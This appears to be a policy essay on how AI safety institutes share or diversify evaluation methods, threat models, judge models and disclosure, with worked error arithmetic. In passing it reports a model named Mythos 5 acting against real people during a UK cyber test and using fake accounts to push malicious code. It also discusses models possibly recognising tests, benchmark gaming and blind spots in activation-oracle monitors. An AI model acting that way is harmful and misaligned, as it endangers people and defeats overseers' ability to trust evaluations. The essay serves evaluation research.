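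A second team also helps find mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for attacks on real systems missed one incident, which came to light only because the company was collecting transcripts to share with METR. METR did not have to spot the mistake itself. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a survey question as a "no". In both cases Anthropic had to show METR its records, but the two organisations did not have to use the same method.

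Small institutes gain a say in common tests, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks and Canada did with its objection to a copyright question. It is less clear that small institutes are learning to run tests themselves.

The claim that common tests save developers money is so far only an assertion. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that standardised evaluations could cut companies' costs across borders and help new companies enter the market, but it gives no figures. Drug companies save money when regulators accept the same animal studies because the companies pay for those studies. Institutes run many of their own tests, so common tests would mainly save AI developers staff time and computing. The saving could be larger in the EU, where developers have to evaluate their most powerful models themselves.

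There is also little evidence on whether developers seek out lenient testers. They could, because nine of the Network's ten members can test a closed model only with the developer's consent, and the companies that signed the White House accord choose their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this with standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and might benefit from more auditing, but these rules would restrict them too. None of the rules requires auditors to run the same tests.

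### Ranking models or judging one

Whether a common method helps depends on what people want to know. Suppose ten institutes measure how often a model completes a dangerous task. Each institute's method is typically off by 6 percentage points, perhaps because the prompts are too weak, and luck in individual runs adds a typical error of 3 points.

| Use of the results | Typical error with ten separate methods | Typical error with one common method |
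|---|---|---|
| Comparing one institute's result for model A with another's for model B | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Averaging all ten institutes' results for one model | 2.1 points | 6.1 points |

When two models are compared using a common method, the method's error affects both equally and cancels out. The remaining error is √(2 × 3²) ≈ 4.2, instead of √(2 × (6² + 3²)) ≈ 9.5 with separate methods. But the common method's error does not cancel out in an average of ten results for one model, where the typical error is √(6² + 3²/10) ≈ 6.1, compared with √((6² + 3²)/10) ≈ 2.1 for separate methods. This assumes that separate methods make independent errors and that the common method makes the same error for every model. If those assumptions hold only partly, both advantages shrink.

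Governments should therefore prefer a common method for ranking models, but several methods for judging whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The second purpose is closer to the reason they set up the institutes. More runs reduce random error in both cases.

### Which layers to share

Common reporting rules mainly remove noise. ISED wants evaluators to disclose any conflict of interest, in addition to the details the Network already asks for. It also warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. A template can hide a problem that doesn't fit any of its fields, so it should leave room for anything that surprised the testers.

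Institutes should also share logs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that in transcripts of AI agents handling customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The agents' final scores would not have revealed this. An institute with a different threat model could search another institute's logs in the same way for a danger that the other had not considered. This would cost much less than a new test.

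Protocols need a common minimum, but institutes should be free to exceed it. If an agent carries out a dangerous task in 30 percent of attempts, a single run will miss this 70 percent of the time, while five runs will all miss it 17 percent of the time. The Princeton researchers run each task five times. Requiring every institute to run each task at least five times would reduce noise, but requiring them all to stop at five or use the same prompts would spread errors across institutes.

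For some dangers, even a minimum standard may be premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish their evidence before anyone tries to verify claims against a standard.

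Shared software removes some noise but spreads any bug that its users miss. Institutes can limit this risk by repeating a random sample of runs in a second program. If a bug changes 5 percent of results, a sample of 59 runs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected run. For a bug that changes 0.5 percent, the sample has to be about ten times as large. Results also vary by chance, so testers would need to compare logs before blaming the software. Someone also has to keep funding the second program, even if nearly everyone prefers Inspect.

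Test items are riskier to share. The Princeton researchers found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. An agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident when the key marked that answer wrong. The faulty key had lowered almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own success, which improved on a set of tasks without known errors. Institutes could still put their results on one scale if each ran, for example, the same 50 questions plus 150 of its own.

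Sharing threat models can cause the most harm, because nobody tests for a danger that is missing from every list. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR pointed out in its May review that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it can fully automate it. A reviewer who had started from Anthropic's threat model might have missed this gap. Institutes should publish their lists of dangers, but each should write its own before reading the others.

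Sharing suppliers also spreads errors, as when a fault in Irregular's mock network affected four developers. Judge models may carry a similar risk if they are closely related to the models they examine. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models that researchers train to report on another model's internal activity. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but was worse at detecting the fixation of the model it came from. A test with 20 models that held secret words showed the same pattern. These quirks are artificial, and a dangerous tendency might be easier or harder to notice.

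Developers already ask models for opinions on their own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from Claude models. Such a review may catch mistakes in an argument, but it is not independent.

### Objections to deliberate variety

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division for private auditors, who would follow a standard process and report structure but choose their own methods and measures. The main objection to keeping methods different is the work it takes. Before the release of Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. If one of the most experienced testers runs short of hard tasks, ten institutes can't each be expected to write a complete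 set.

Institutes don't each need their own method, because each extra method usually catches fewer new dangers than the one before. For each major danger, two or three institutes could maintain separate tests and the others could borrow them.

Another objection is that variety brings in weak tests, which raise false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. A good test finds 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of the safe ones, while a weak test finds 50 percent and wrongly flags 20 percent. If a flag from either test counts and their errors are independent, adding the weak test raises the number of dangerous models found from 40 to 45 and the number of safe models flagged from about 48 to 228. That is about 36 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous model found.

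A test is therefore not worth running just because it is different. Institutes should first try it on models with planted dangers and on old, weak models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. A crude second measure can still be useful, as the leverage ratio is for banks, but a flag from a weak test should lead to a closer look, not a public warning.

Small institutes may be unable to build even one good test. They can still add variety where it takes the least work, by writing threat models, marking answers in their own languages and reading other institutes' logs. They can also work in pairs. South Korea and Singapore recently completed joint tests of whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five-step roadmap*. At the least, a small institute can reach its own conclusion from shared evidence, as drug regulators do. But if all the small institutes borrow their tests from the same large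 one, they add no independent tests.

### METR's second look at Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic based its assessment of the risk from misalignment (harmful aims or habits that developers did not intend) on eight claims. These include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

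Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), then reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

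How long a verdict remains valid depends on the reason for it. Good safeguards may also work on the next model, but limited ability stops being a reason for confidence once a more capable model arrives. The two verdicts are also not two independent grounds for confidence, because METR doubted much of Anthropic's case.

For this second look, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". A review of this kind can find weak arguments but would probably miss false data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the text, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

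METR's other reviews follow the same pattern. In May it said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the company's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Institutes that compare results should record their reasons too, because the verdicts alone would show complete agreement despite these disputes.

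### Private and blind tests

ISED proposes that evaluators keep part of every test set private, because public questions can end up in a model's training data. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the public ones. ISED suggests that the Network's members could keep the private questions. It doesn't specify how much to withhold, but notes that developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training, so a small private portion may not help much.

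If an institute sends private questions through a developer's ordinary programming interface, the developer can record them. Errors in a private set may also last longer, because outsiders can't check the answer key the way the Princeton researchers did, though a second institute could check it in confidence. If all ten institutes used the same private set, it would be as much of a monoculture as a public one.

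Blind testing is meant to stop developers from preparing for the questions. In July 2026, NIST unveiled a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A month later, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for proprietary benchmarks. In principle, such an environment can hide the questions from the developer and the model's inner workings from the tester.

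Neither approach stops a model from recognising an artificial setting. If every developer's models are tested on the same exclusive questions, the results are comparable but contain the same errors.

### Replication and rotation

A second team is most useful if it forms its own view before it sees the first team's. After Mythos 5 acted against real people in nine of 43 runs of a British test, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute published separate analyses side by side, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. A joint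 report might have given only one explanation or left the question out.

But both teams were studying the same incident. A stricter arrangement would give the second team the model and the danger to test for, but not the first team's test or result. The second team would submit its result to a third institute before the two teams compared results. This would also avoid a weakness in the Network's guidance, under which evaluators look hardest for mistakes when their results differ from the developer's. Replication could double the cost of a test, so institutes would probably have to limit it to findings that might affect a release.

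Institutes and developers could also rotate their suppliers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same four developers that Irregular's fault affected. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). There is no sign that METR has made a comparable mistake, but a weakness in its reasoning could affect the assessments of all four companies.

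Few organisations could replace an existing reviewer, and a new one needs time to learn how a company works. A developer with two reviewers could replace one at a time, so that someone always knows the history. Rotating reviewers will achieve little if the new one hires from the same laboratories as the old one or uses the same judge model.

### What to disclose, and to whom

ISED's plan for selective disclosure would give different information to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments' institutes, and to developers, who need details of a weakness to fix it. When test data are dangerous, evaluators would publish how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps some invented examples. They would share successful attacks only with organisations that have a role in making models safer. Institutes could then exchange logs without publishing them.

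This is difficult when a company owns the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see a lot of internal information, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that they depended on redacted evidence, and describe in general terms what was missing. In its earlier report on four developers, by contrast, METR could say that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

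Every institute could add such a statement to its reports with almost no effort, and readers would know how much they had to take on trust. Another team should still examine the redacted evidence, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Under ISED's plan, a trusted institute could do so.

Governments may also refuse to disclose information. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for the documents.

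### Measuring a monoculture

Institutes could measure how close they are to a monoculture without revealing any test questions. The simplest measure is the share of test runs for a given danger that rely on the most common test set, program, judge model or supplier.

A single share doesn't show how the rest is divided, so it helps to calculate an effective number of sources too, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. If 70 percent of runs use one judge, 20 percent a second and 10 percent a third, the effective number is 1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 1.9. Even this may overstate how many independent sources there are. Three judges with equal shares would count as three, but the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues studied were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

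| What to measure | Warning sign | Why the figure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that use the most common test set | More than half | Sets with different names may contain the same questions |
| Share of runs that use the most common judge model | More than half | Judges from different companies share errors |
| Share of testers that rely on one supplier | More than half | Separate suppliers may use the same subcontractor |
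| Dangers on two institutes' lists, as a share of those on either | A steady rise, with few new dangers | Broad headings can hide different tests |
| Share of planted dangers missed by one test that another finds | Close to zero | Real dangers may be unlike planted ones |
| Share of important findings that a second team repeats without seeing the first result | A steady fall | The second team may use the same tools |

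The limit of one half follows from the definition of a monoculture, but institutes may want to act before the share gets that high when the danger is severe. They should not worry about a high share for reporting rules. They should count only runs that contributed to a finding, because otherwise an institute could improve its figures by buying a second judge and ignoring its results.

Members could send the figures to the Network in confidence, and the Network could publish only the totals. The British institute coordinates the Network but also makes Inspect, which may well be the most common program, so another member should do the counting. The count should also cover developers' suppliers. Such a count could have shown in early 2026 that several developers depended on Irregular, but not that Irregular's mock network was open to the internet.
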